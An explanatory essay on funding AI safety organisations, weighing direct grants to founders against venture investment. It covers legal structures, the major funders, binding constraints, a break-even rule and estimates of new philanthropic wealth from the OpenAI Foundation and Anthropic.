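# Should AI safety donors fund founders directly when money is not the scarce resource?

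## How AI safety organisations are paid for

AI safety organisations are research groups, auditors, policy institutes and training programmes that work to reduce the risk of advanced artificial intelligence causing a catastrophe. The companies that build large AI models employ their own safety staff, but organisations outside those companies need someone else to pay for their salaries and computing. For most of the field's history, that money has come from a handful of wealthy donors. A *safety funder* is a donor, foundation or grantmaking organisation that aims to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. Since about 2025, some safety funders have had, or have expected to have, more money than existing organisations can readily use. One proposal is that they use *direct funding*, which means giving a founder (a person who starts and leads a new organisation) the money to start or enlarge it, so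 that the founder doesn't have to wait for investors or customers.

To see what the proposal would change, suppose an engineer who has spent five years testing models at an AI company wants to found an independent auditing group. It would test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a weapon, and publish the results. She expects to need five staff and $1 million for the first year. She can seek the money as a gift or sell part of the organisation, but the legal form she chooses largely determines which of these she can do.

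### Nonprofit, company, or public benefit corporation

A nonprofit has no owners. It may charge fees and take in more than it spends, but it must put any surplus back into its stated purpose. A for-profit company belongs to its shareholders, who have a claim on its profits and on the proceeds if somebody buys it. This ownership is called equity, and a share is one unit of it. A nonprofit cannot sell shares because it has no ownership to divide and the law bars it from paying out profits to private owners.

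A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company that has a stated public purpose and can sell shares like any other company. The code of Delaware, where many American companies register, requires a PBC's directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company may consider other people's interests only so far as this serves the stockholders financially, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). The public purpose has limited legal protection, though, because the statute gives the intended beneficiaries no claim against the directors, and in 2020 Delaware dropped the supermajority vote that a company once needed to give up PBC status.

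### The grant road

A grant is a gift of money for a stated purpose, and the funder gets neither repayment nor ownership. If the engineer sets up a nonprofit, her first obstacle is administrative. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, considers a nonprofit only if it has charity status or a fiscal sponsor, meaning an existing charity that receives the money on the project's behalf and is responsible for how the project spends it.

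She then writes an application setting out the problem, the team, the plan and a budget. She sends it to a grantmaker, who investigates proposals and recommends which to fund. The grantmaker will typically interview her, call people who have worked with her, and ask whether anyone else would do these audits if she did not. How long this takes varies widely. At Coefficient Giving, the largest safety funder, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker, according to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the organisation's own account of its recent changes. Its staff approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after they first spoke to him. Tsimerman holds a Fields Medal, so an unknown engineer would probably wait longer.

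The Survival and Flourishing Fund makes grants in scheduled rounds, each lasting six to eight months, in which a panel of recommenders compares all the proposals. An applicant first tries for a "speculation grant", an early payment that a single member of a group of trusted individuals can approve. The money usually arrives within a month of approval, and the grant guarantees the application a place in the full round.

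The first grant may well be smaller than the founder hoped. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, which specialises in new projects, typically gives between $10,000 and $150,000 and rarely goes above $300,000. That would pay for a pilot audit or two, whose results would support a bigger application elsewhere. Say she eventually gets $2 million for two years. Well before the money runs out she has to apply for a renewal, and the funder will want to know what the audits found and whether any company changed its behaviour as a result. A renewal can be very large. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. That is more than double what Epoch had received from the same source in the previous four years. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund warns past recipients that earlier support guarantees nothing, and it changes its recommenders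 from one round to the next. Two years of funding is a short time to offer senior hires, and a founder with only one funder has little to fall back on if her renewal is refused.

Funders sometimes practise *active grantmaking*, in which they identify a missing project, recruit someone to found it and help it start, rather than responding to applications. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Muehlhauser (2025) writes that Coefficient Giving has done this several times and that it takes much more staff time than handling applications and renewals.

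### The market road

Now suppose the engineer sets up a company, perhaps a PBC, and looks for venture investors. Venture firms buy stakes in young companies, expecting most to disappoint and a few to repay the whole fund many times over. Her first substantial sale of ownership to outsiders is called the seed round.

At this stage investors often sign a contract for shares in the future instead of buying shares outright. The usual contract is the SAFE, short for "simple agreement for future equity", which the startup investor Y Combinator introduced in 2013. The investor pays now, and the agreement converts into shares when the company next sells shares at a fixed price. A "valuation cap" limits the price at which the conversion happens, and so protects the early investor if the company has become expensive by then. Y Combinator's *The SAFE* works through the arithmetic for a founder who wants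 to raise $1 million and part with 15 per cent of the company:

$1 million ÷ 0.15 ≈ $6.7 million

The cap, which includes the new money, is therefore about $6.7 million. In a smaller, real example, the Safe AI Fund offers $100,000 with a $10 million cap, as McKay reports in *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups*. If that cap also includes the new money, the fund is buying about 1 per cent of the company.

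After raising the $1 million, the engineer has to find revenue. AI developers might pay for audits, and so might banks and hospitals that want to know whether a model is safe to use. Once she has some customers, she can raise a larger "Series A" round, in which investors buy shares at an agreed price. If they take 20 per cent, everyone else's portion shrinks by a fifth, so the seed investors go from 15 per cent to 12, and the founder and her staff from 85 to 68.

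The new investors will probably want a seat on the board, which can dismiss the chief executive and must approve major decisions. TypeSafe AI, an AI software company with no particular connection to safety, raised $870 million in October 2026. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, the lead investor, joined its board, as the company noted in *TypeSafe A raises Series AI* (2026). Each further round brings in more money, leaves the founder with a smaller share of the company and often adds another investor to the board.

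Investors get their money back at the exit, when the business is bought by another company or lists its shares on a stock exchange. If the auditing company were sold for $100 million straight after the Series A, the seed investors would get roughly $12 million for their $1 million, leaving aside any special rights negotiated by later investors. If the company instead covered its costs every year and published excellent audits for two decades, the same investors might get almost nothing. Venture money therefore comes with pressure to grow, whatever the investors think about AI risk.

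A PBC's board has more freedom than an ordinary board when the company is sold. On 29 July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery held that directors of a PBC need not maximise stockholder value when they approve a change of control. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (2026) describes the ruling as the first on this question. The engineer's board could therefore choose a buyer who would keep the audits independent over one who offered more money.

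### Who the funders and investors are

Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Good Ventures still supplies most of the money, and Coefficient Giving's staff find and investigate the grants. *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving* (2025) reports that together they have given away more than $4 billion across many causes.

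The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds mainly for one donor, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Longview Philanthropy, founded in 2018 by the barrister Natalie Cargill, mainly advises wealthy donors, and most of the money it moves is theirs. Manifund is a public online platform that gives selected people, called regrantors, budgets to spend as they choose, sometimes within days. Two other nonprofits look set to give far more than Manifund in 2026: the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in the AI company OpenAI, and Macroscopic, a Swiss organisation that both donates and invests.

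The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a running guide to the field from 2026, puts rough figures on their AI safety giving:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million |
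| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |

Many of the guide's figures are guesses from public information, and some dollars are counted twice because funders give through one another. Even so, funding is clearly concentrated. The guide's 2025 estimates for all the funders it covers add up to about $550 million, and Coefficient Giving accounts for more than 70 per cent of that. Coefficient Giving's own total for 2025 is lower, at $351 million, for technical safety, security and training new people.

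The safety-minded investors put far smaller sums into each company. Geoff Ralston, a former president of Y Combinator, runs the Safe AI Fund, whose investments include Lucid Computing, a company that verifies where AI computations physically take place. Juniper Ventures invests only in AI assurance, meaning products and services that check whether AI systems are secure and reliable. It launched its first fund in 2024 and has since raised a second, according to DNV, which backed the second. Lionheart Ventures and Mythos Ventures also back companies with safety in mind. Some organisations both donate and invest. Halcyon Futures makes grants and investments and helps new projects start, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund will consider a company for either a grant or an investment, case by case.

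### What a binding constraint is

The argument over direct funding depends on the economic concept of a *binding constraint*, the input whose shortage limits results, so that adding more of the other inputs achieves little. Suppose every new safety organisation needs one capable founder and $1 million a year. The field can then run only as many organisations as it has capable founders or millions of dollars a year, whichever is fewer.

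Suppose each organisation needs one founder and $1 million. With ten founders and $4 million, money limits the field to four organisations, and another $1 million would fund a fifth. With ten founders and $40 million, the field gets ten organisations and has $30 million left over. At that point, another founder would add an organisation, but doubling the money to $80 million would not.

In practice, money can sometimes increase the supply of founders, for instance by matching the salary that a good candidate would give up at an AI company. Time to investigate proposals may be a third input. Without it, founders can go unfunded even when both founders and money are plentiful. Coefficient Giving names its own staff time as the main constraint on its work.

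### From too little money to too few founders

AI safety has depended on a few donors since the field began. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first organisations to study extinction risk from AI, started in 2000 and relied on gifts from a small group. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, date the first big change to 2015, when Elon Musk gave $10 million to the newly founded Future of Life Institute. Open Philanthropy began its AI risk programme the next year, quickly became the main grantmaker, and had given $330 million by 2023.

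Other funders stayed away partly because of market incentives. According to Coefficient Giving, the rewards for making AI more capable come quickly and go to the leading companies, while the risks are distant, uncertain and fall mostly on others, so customers have little reason to pay for many kinds of safety work. As a result, what existed in the field could depend on one organisation's preferences. The December 2024 post *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* lists work that Open Philanthropy was not funding or was only partly funding, including many think tanks outside the United States that did not want to seem under American influence, and political campaigns, to which foundations cannot contribute.

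In 2023 the usual complaint was about money. AI safety had lost a major donor when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the previous November, smaller funds were short, and research groups and training programmes were turning away people they thought could contribute. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd, who helps run the research training programme MATS, argued that the main limit was now a shortage of training programmes and founders. Applications to MATS were growing 1.8-fold a year, he wrote, while the number of working researchers was growing only 1.25-fold. Kidd is a founder and discloses this as a conflict of interest. But Muehlhauser, who works on the funding side, wrote much the same a month later. Most of the useful projects he could list had nobody working on them, he said, mainly because promising applications did not arrive. In May 2026 *AI safety is extremely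 bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient Giving recruitment post, argued that the field was short of people to investigate proposals and seek out founders.

The older complaint about a shortage of money persisted. In October 2025, weeks before Kidd's post, Open Philanthropy itself still called efforts to reduce AI risks "profoundly underfunded" in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). The two complaints can both be true, because a group that the dominant funder turns down can be desperate for money while that funder cannot find anyone to start the projects it wants.

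## The argument for funding founders directly

The case for direct funding has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Safety funders have, or soon will have, more money than good places to put it.
2. Important projects are missing because nobody is starting them.
3. The market will finance those projects late, never, or only in an altered form.
4. Safety funders should therefore pay founders to start them now.

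These steps come from different people, not all of whom accept the conclusion. Some who agree that money is plentiful and founders are scarce think founders should respond by starting companies.

### More money than places to put it

In May 2026, Nan Ransohoff's widely shared essay *The third wave of American philanthropy* popularised the idea that donations would soon exceed what organisations could use. She expected hundreds of billions of dollars to become available from sources such as the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees. According to a sceptical reply, *Silicon Valley Can't See Half the Social Sector*, she wants new "philanthropic startups" to receive the money because the new donors doubt that existing organisations can absorb so much or spend it fast enough.

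Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, discussed the essay at a public event in July (transcribed in Asterisk as *What should we do about all this AI money?*). He found Ransohoff's rough totals reasonable, but stressed that they depend on the valuations of two volatile companies and that nobody knows how quickly the money will arrive. The first premise is therefore partly a forecast.

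### Projects that nobody is starting

Luke Muehlhauser, who leads the AI governance and policy team at Coefficient Giving, put forward the second premise in late 2025, in a post advertising for recruiters who would seek out founders. He wrote that perhaps most activities that would improve the outcome of advanced AI have no significant project devoted to them. His examples include policy advice in countries that safety groups have neglected, better ways for companies and governments to defuse a crisis, a fuller system for reporting AI incidents, and technology to check that countries comply with an AI treaty. He also wants new security software, such as a router program that would help AI companies block attempts to steal their models.

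Muehlhauser blames the gaps mainly on a lack of promising applications. But a grantmaker sees only the applications that arrive, not why other people don't apply. An engineer might give up on treaty verification because she can't go a year without pay, because she has never heard that anyone would fund it, or because the problem is too hard. A grant would solve the first problem and publicity would solve the second, but neither would make the engineering easier.

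Coefficient Giving has since acted on the diagnosis with *Project Tailwind*, a public call for founders of ambitious AI safety projects. The call states that "top talent is the bottleneck to progress". The project includes talent scouts, a bounty for anyone who refers a successful founder, and pitch days.

In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd reports that applications to MATS from would-be researchers are growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of working researchers is growing 1.25-fold. Applications from people offering to mentor them are growing 2.2-fold. Kidd attributes the gap to a shortage of training programmes and founders. Kidd wants the field to become 10 to 100 times larger in eight years. At its present growth rate, it would become about six times larger, since 1.25⁸ ≈ 6. If it grew as fast as the researchers' applications, it would become about 110 times larger.

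Kidd blames the shortage of founders on status, pay and temperament. AI safety researchers get more prestige, and often more money, than people who build organisations. Kidd also thinks the cautious, theoretical people who worry most about AI seldom start companies. In Kidd's view, grantmakers have made the shortage worse by sometimes deliberately holding back the growth of young organisations.

The growth rates are weaker evidence than they look, because they come from one programme and a rise in applications doesn't show how many applicants would do useful work. MATS took 33 per cent of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 per cent in summer 2025, which could mean that it turns away many good people or that it now attracts many weak ones. Even if most are good, existing organisations might be able to hire them. Oliver Habryka of the online forum LessWrong made this objection in reply to Kidd,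 arguing that anyone who simply wants the field to grow can join one of its large employers and help it recruit. Kidd answered that a great founder would achieve more by starting a new research group or training programme.

If Kidd is right about status and temperament, money will solve only part of the problem. Many of Kidd's own remedies concern recognition and contacts, such as more podcast interviews with founders and events where they can meet. But money does remove one obstacle. Open Philanthropy's early blog post *Funder-initiated startups* noted that funders had taken a leading part in creating many major nonprofits, whereas investors seldom come up with the companies they back. It suggested that people who start a nonprofit without a committed funder take a big financial risk with no prospect of a large reward. They also can't prove themselves by growing slowly on sales, as a company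 can. At the time, Open Philanthropy regarded creating an organisation as "something of a last resort" because it took much more work than supporting an existing one.

### What the market will and won't finance

Project Tailwind wants founders who will pursue "social good that the markets won't provide on their own". The usual economic reason is that some of this work produces *public goods*, which markets undersupply because their benefits can't be limited to those who pay. Even Carol N and Austin Chen (2026), who favour companies, accept this in *Don't default to nonprofit*, an article for the funding platform Manifund. They say a company is rewarded only for what it can withhold from people who don't pay, and only for serving users who can afford it.

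The argument for direct funding is stronger for some of Muehlhauser's examples than for others. A public record of AI incidents would help everyone who uses or regulates AI, whether or not they had paid for it, so investors may never finance one. Governments might buy treaty-verification equipment once a treaty exists, but negotiators may want to see it working before they sign, so the market would pay too late. Direct funding is harder to justify for security software, because AI companies already have a reason to buy it.

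The market may also finance something other than what the founder set out to build. Habryka predicts that young people encouraged to found something "in AI safety" will typically end up making practice tasks for training AI models, loosely connected to safety, and selling them to the large developers. Kidd replied that only two such companies had come out of the AI safety field, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. Habryka answered that these tasks had only recently become very profitable, and he offered to bet that many more such companies would appear within a year or two.

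### The rival conclusion: start a company

Austin Chen thinks plentiful donations make this a good time to start a company. In June 2026 he launched Surplus, a three-month incubator for software startups. Manifund organises it with Mox, a San Francisco workspace, and it offers founders $100,000 on a SAFE with a $2 million cap, or 5 per cent of the company. Founders committed to running a nonprofit might get a grant instead, but Chen (2026) warns in *Surplus* that the organisers will try to talk them out of it.

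Chen reasons that charities can both buy services from companies and invest in them. If donors give nonprofits billions of dollars, the nonprofits will need software, recruiters and other services that companies can sell them. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, a recorded conversation with Habryka, Chen adds that it's healthier for organisations to charge each other a fair price than to give everything away, because prices help them coordinate. He agrees that organisations, people and good ideas become scarce when there is a lot of money. He therefore accepts the first two premises, but he rejects the third because he thinks donors can create a market by being good customers.

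This works best for things that a funded organisation would budget for, such as a hiring platform or a tool for reviewing grant applications. It works less well for public information. One commenter on *Surplus* pointed out that about half of the examples in Chen's announcement were nonprofits or close to it. In the conversation with Chen, Habryka said that AI 2027, a well-known website with a scenario for AI progress, had earned nothing. Chen conceded that such projects were the hardest to make money from. A company that sells only to donor-funded organisations also still depends on donors. If Coefficient Giving cut its grants, many of the company's customers would have to cut their spending at the same time.

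For projects with no natural customer, Chen wants the largest funders to pay for good results after the fact, through prizes or by promising to buy a result if someone produces it. Investors would finance the work in the meantime, hoping to share in the payment. Chen acknowledges that this would still need teams of capable grantmakers to decide what each project had achieved and what it was worth. They would be judging results instead of plans, which is probably easier.

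### Does abundance favour the nonprofit or the company?

The most direct exchange on this question took place in July 2026, in the comments under the Manifund article. Carol N and Chen had argued that companies could let the field grow without relying on a few trusted grantmakers, whose number could not keep pace if funding grew a hundredfold. Ben Stewart, who works at Longview Philanthropy but was giving his own views, thought this was a strange reason to seek investors. He argued that more donor money should make grants faster and larger, which would remove much of what makes nonprofits unattractive. Founders would spend less time raising money and could plan for faster growth. He thought the near future might be the easiest time in history to found an ambitious nonprofit.

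Chen doubted that grants would become much less painful. His own projects had spent weeks to months stuck in what he calls "funder chicken", where each of two funders asks why the other isn't paying. Investors, by contrast, compete to get into a good company. Stewart replied that funders hold back because they want to save their money for projects that nobody else will support. If they all had more money than projects, they would have less reason to wait for each other.

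Carol N then asked whether Coefficient Giving and Longview were really short of money. If fear of funding harmful or low-quality projects slows them down, she wrote, a larger budget won't make them faster. Stewart saw grounds for optimism but didn't want to speak for the organisations or use private information. The disagreement depends on the answer, because plentiful money makes grants easier to get if funders have been short of money, but helps much less if they have been reluctant to trust applicants.

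Stewart also challenged the idea that venture capital distributes money more efficiently. Using loose estimates, he put venture investment at $4 million to $8 million a year per employee. Coefficient Giving distributes about $5.9 million per employee if it gives $1 billion a year with 170 staff. On these figures, venture firms handle far more money mainly because they employ far more people. But this average doesn't show how much work it takes to start something new. One late investment of $500 million in an established company raises the average as much as a thousand first investments of $500,000, and takes far less investigation.

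Chen and Stewart also disagree about whether a large funder should start organisations at all. Chen thinks early-stage funding is not one of Coefficient Giving's main skills and would rather see many separate funders do it. Stewart argues that organisations can grow only so fast before parts of them stop working. Once a funder's best grantees are growing as fast as they can, it has to help start new ones if it wants the field to grow further. This point links the argument's premises to its conclusion, provided that starting new organisations is worth the resources it takes.

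### A break-even rule

A grant uses up money and a grantmaker's time, both of which could have gone to something else. Direct funding is the better choice when

mission value gained over the market route > (dollars × value of a dollar in its best other use) + (hours × value of a grantmaker's hour in its best other use)

The gain from a grant depends on what would happen without it. If investors would never back the engineer who wants to found an auditing group, and she would stay in her job, the gain is everything the group would achieve, minus any good she would have done in that job. If investors would back her in three years, the gain is roughly three years of audits. If they would back her now, but only to sell confidential reports to AI companies, the gain is the difference in value between public audits and private ones.

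That difference could be large. Stewart points out that a few organisations make most of the profits, and that a few may also do most of the good. A founder who wants to be among the best at either usually has to put it ahead of everything else, so Stewart expects few organisations to excel at both.

The figures below are illustrative, with mission value in arbitrary units. A $5 million grant would take 100 hours of a grantmaker's time and produce 3 more units of mission value than the market route.

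| | Value of $1 million elsewhere | Value of an hour elsewhere | Cost of the money | Cost of the time | Total cost | Fund it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money scarce | 1 | 0.01 | 5 | 1 | 6 | No |
| Money plentiful | 0.2 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Money plentiful, time scarce | 0.2 | 0.03 | 1 | 3 | 4 | No |

When money becomes plentiful, the combined value of the money and time the grant uses falls from 6 units to 2. That is less than the gain of 3, so the grant becomes worthwhile. If an hour of the grantmaker's time then becomes three times as valuable, the total rises to 4 and the grant is no longer worthwhile. Even free money wouldn't help much at that point, because the time alone would be worth 3 units, as much as the whole gain. Plentiful money therefore supports direct funding only if good judgement isn't scarce.

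### How cheap money raises the price of judgement

The last two rows of the table are connected, because plentiful money can make a grantmaker's hour more valuable. Suppose the same grantmaker has a second proposal waiting, which would also take 100 hours, cost $2.5 million and produce a gain of 3.5 units. When $1 million is worth 1 unit elsewhere, the second proposal yields 3.5 − 2.5 = 1 unit after subtracting the value of the money elsewhere, or 0.01 units per hour. When $1 million is worth only 0.2 units elsewhere, it yields 3.5 − 0.5 = 3 units, or 0.03 per hour.

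If good proposals are waiting for a grantmaker's attention, a fall in the value of money makes each hour spent on them more productive, so an hour spent elsewhere gives up more value. The funder should compare proposals by what they yield per hour of the grantmaker's time. The first proposal yields 3 − 1 = 2 units, or 0.02 per hour, which is less than the second yields, so the second should take priority.

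This matters for Muehlhauser's missing projects, which require time-consuming active grantmaking. In the example with plentiful money, the grant is worthwhile up to 200 hours of work if an hour is worth 0.01, but only up to about 67 if an hour is worth 0.03. The lack of applications is a reason to fund founders directly, but it also means each grant takes more time to arrange.

Hiring more people to read proposals won't solve the problem on its own, because the hard part is telling good proposals from bad ones. Habryka argues that in AI safety "we don't have the forces of the market on our side". A company that makes something useless will usually run out of customers, but a safety organisation can carry on for years if its funders are mistaken. He therefore wants founders who understand the field's problems well enough to correct themselves. In the same discussion, the researcher Neel Nanda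 said that founders constantly have to judge what is best, with nobody to defer to and often no clear sign when they are wrong. He generally recommends gaining experience in the field before founding an organisation. Kidd thinks people learn to found organisations mainly by doing it, and that some who would become good at it are being put off.

Funders can delegate by giving successful founders a budget to pass on to other projects, as Manifund does. This helps, but it also takes time. Stewart guesses that doing it well takes at least a fifth of a person's working week, and that the most common failure is leaving much of the budget unspent. The founders with the best records are also the ones whose time is most valuable to their own organisations.

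### Why abundance makes venture money less valuable

Much of the case for safety companies rests on a shortage of donations. In April 2025, *Consider starting a for-profit company instead* argued that many nonprofits lacked funding and that people who shared their values could help by getting rich and donating. BlueDot's *AI safety needs startups* relies partly on venture funding being much larger than philanthropic funding. These arguments weaken as donations grow, because the outside investment a founder brings in then relieves a smaller shortage.

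In the example, a company that raises $5 million from investors saves donors $5 million, which is worth 5 units when money is scarce and only 1 when it is plentiful. The break-even rule already includes this difference, because the saving is the cost of the grant that donors don't have to make. A funder who also treated the difference as a separate point in favour of grants would be counting it twice.

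The table leaves out profits that a founder might donate later. Suppose the company has a one-in-ten chance of leaving its founder with $20 million to donate. The expected donation is $2 million, worth 2 units when money is scarce and 0.4 when it is plentiful. This is a benefit of the market route, so the funder should subtract it from the gain of 3, which leaves 1 unit in the first case and 2.6 in the other two. None of the three decisions changes, but this benefit of the market route is only a fifth as large when money is plentiful.

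The later donation may also come too late to be much use. Coefficient Giving argues that money now is worth more than money in two years, because organisations need time to hire and expand. Founders often wait much longer than two years to sell a company.

Other reasons for starting a company still apply when donations are plentiful. Customers quickly show a company whether its product is useful, and shares in the company can attract staff whom a charity couldn't afford. *Why AI safety should be for-profit* adds that founders of successful companies gain credibility and influence as well as capital. Donors can't buy a founder a reputation for having built something that thousands of businesses use.

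### Why money still has a cost

Spare money is useful even when money isn't the scarce resource. In the earlier example of a field with ten founders and $40 million, the spare $30 million could buy computing time for the ten organisations or give them enough to hire better people, and Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to ask for both. The funder could also save the money for a year when more founders are available.

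Coefficient Giving expects to keep refusing many proposals, "even good ones", so that it can concentrate on its most important bets. Even a well-funded organisation, then, may turn down a good project. These refusals don't show how much Coefficient Giving values a dollar, because it describes staff time as its main limit.

Many donors can also give outside AI safety. At the Asterisk event, the political theorist Rob Reich suggested that donors who don't know what to do with their money should give a substantial share to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in poverty. GiveDirectly can take very large sums without much extra judgement from the donor. For anyone willing to give to it, a dollar is worth at least what it would achieve there, however crowded AI safety becomes.

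Two donors can therefore reasonably disagree about the same proposal. In the example, with an hour worth 0.01 units, the grant breaks even when $1 million is worth 0.4 units elsewhere. A donor who gives only to AI safety and has run short of good options might put that value at 0.2 and fund the engineer. Another donor, who would otherwise pay for malaria treatment and thinks $1 million achieves 0.5 units there, faces a total cost of 3.5 units and should turn the engineer down.

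## Is money really not the constraint?

Most of the large figures quoted in support of the first premise measure wealth that donors have promised to give away, but a founder needs cash in a particular year. To work out how much usable cash the pledges will provide in a year, a safety funder has to estimate how much wealth donors have pledged, how much of it they can sell, what share they give each year, what share of that goes to AI safety, and how much of that the field can spend well. The funder then multiplies these estimates together, so an early mistake carries through to the final figure.

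### Wealth pledged

Nan Ransohoff, who is head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, published her estimate on 19 May 2026. Ransohoff added up three pools of money:

| Pool | Arithmetic | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of a company worth $850 billion | about $220 billion |
| Anthropic's seven co-founders | 80% of a 13% stake in a company worth $900 billion | about $90 billion |
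| Anthropic's employees | an older estimate of $20 billion to $40 billion, raised because the company had grown | about $60 billion |
| Total | | about $370 billion |

She then assumed these donors would want to spend 10 per cent a year, which gives $37 billion. For her upper figure, she assumed both companies would double in value and the donors would spend 15 per cent. That gives $111 billion, which she rounded to $100 billion. Both figures cover every cause, from malaria to AI safety. They are her estimates of what donors may intend to spend, and actual spending could be much lower.

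Other estimates of the same pools are very different. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) values the OpenAI Foundation's stake at about $130 billion, which implies that OpenAI is worth $500 billion. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) puts the employees' pool at $10.9 billion, less than a fifth of Ransohoff's figure.

The co-founders' shares now have a market price, because Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports a debut at $1.5 trillion and a founders' pledge worth $112 billion. The two numbers use different share prices. According to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, the co-founders hold about 1.69 billion shares. At the offer price of $83, their pledge is worth

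1.69 billion × $83 × 0.8 ≈ $112 billion

The $1.5 trillion figure is consistent with the first-day opening price of $111.50 multiplied by the 13.4 billion shares outstanding, both reported in MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). At that price, the pledge would be worth about $151 billion.

Anthropic's share price then fell to $73.85 in late November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). By 3 December it had reached $119.68, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026).

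| Share price | Value of the founders' pledge |
|---|---|
| About $59 (last private funding round) | $79 billion |
| $73.85 (late November low) | $100 billion |
| $83 (offer price) | $112 billion |
| $119.68 (3 December close) | $162 billion |

The pledge therefore gained about $62 billion on paper in less than two weeks, and it could lose as much just as quickly. In September, TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* pointed out that the budget for independent checks on AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. If AI shares fell sharply, many safety organisations would lose prospective funding at the same time, as they did when FTX collapsed in 2022.

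The co-founders can also change their minds, since Anthropic's listing documents, as Sataua reports, describe the pledge as voluntary and revocable and leave the timing and recipients open. They have little reason to hold back for fear of losing control, though, because they vote jointly through a special share, and each can give away up to 98 per cent of their own stake and still have a say in how that share is voted.

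Anthropic has separately promised 5 per cent of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund. Sataua values these shares at about $50 billion at the last private price. They would be worth about $70 billion at the offer price. A safety funder should count very little of this as money for AI safety. Olson reports that Anthropic will own the fund outright and has named AI's effects on jobs as one possible use. Anthropic will continue its safety research inside the company, and it has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving.

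### Wealth that donors can sell

A safety organisation can't pay salaries with a donor's shares until somebody sells them. After a company goes public, "lock-up" agreements stop insiders from selling for a time, so that many sales at once don't push down the price. Anthropic's agreements also stop many employees from giving away most of their shares.

The agreements release the shares in stages. On the first day of trading, employees, former employees and officers other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their combined holdings, subject to other conditions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). MarketWatch gives the later stages:

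| Date | Shares released |
|---|---|
| First day of trading | up to 315 million |
| 15 December 2026 | up to 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million |
| After the annual results | 1.7 billion |

The releases up to 2 February total about 1.6 billion shares, roughly a tenth of the 15.5 billion that the agreements cover. More releases follow each set of quarterly results. Pollard is therefore about right that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring, although some money could reach charities this winter.

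Once the lock-ups end, the market looks large enough for the founders to keep their pledge. To give away a tenth of it in a year, they would have to part with about 135 million shares, valued at the offer price. Investors traded 857 million shares on the first day.

The OpenAI Foundation's stake is harder to turn into cash, because OpenAI was still only planning a listing in the autumn of 2026. Even so, the foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year, according to TNW. That is less than 0.5% of the $220 billion in Ransohoff's estimate.

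### The share given each year

Ransohoff bases her 10 per cent figure on the payout rates of foundations and donor-advised funds. She writes that foundations pay out 5 to 9 per cent of their assets a year on average, and donor-advised funds 20 to 25 per cent. A donor-advised fund is an account held by a charity. The donor gets tax relief when paying money in and can recommend later where it should go.

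Nick Allardice, who runs the cash-transfer charity GiveDirectly, starts from a much lower number. In *The Absorption Problem* (2026), he writes that the very rich usually give about 1.2 per cent of their assets a year. At the Asterisk event in July, Rob Reich gave a similar range, 1 to 1.5 per cent, and said the rate had stayed fairly flat through earlier waves of new wealth.

The payout rates of foundations and donor-advised funds apply to money that donors have already given and can't take back, whereas Allardice's 1.2 per cent applies to everything a rich person owns. The co-founders still own their shares personally, so Allardice's rate is the closer precedent for now. If they move the shares into private foundations, American law will require those foundations to pay out about 5 per cent a year. Donor-advised funds have no such minimum. Their average payout is high, but as Reich noted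 at Asterisk, the industry doesn't publish figures for individual accounts, and some donors leave money in them for a lifetime.

Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) quotes the journalist Michael Kavate, who could find virtually no major billionaires apart from MacKenzie Scott and Chuck Feeney who had consistently spent 10 per cent of their fortunes on philanthropy each year. The historian Benjamin Soskis told Pollard that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe".

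There are reasons to expect more from this group. Somebody who believes that AI will transform the world within ten years has less reason to save money for later decades, as Reich pointed out despite his scepticism about the totals. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving called 10 per cent "not a crazy assumption". Allardice has spoken to dozens of people connected with the new money and expects them to give well above the historical rate. He advises the newly wealthy to give away a tenth of their net worth in the first year, according to the notes to a podcast by the software company Dimagi. But the first real evidence will be what donors do in 2027, when most of them can sell.

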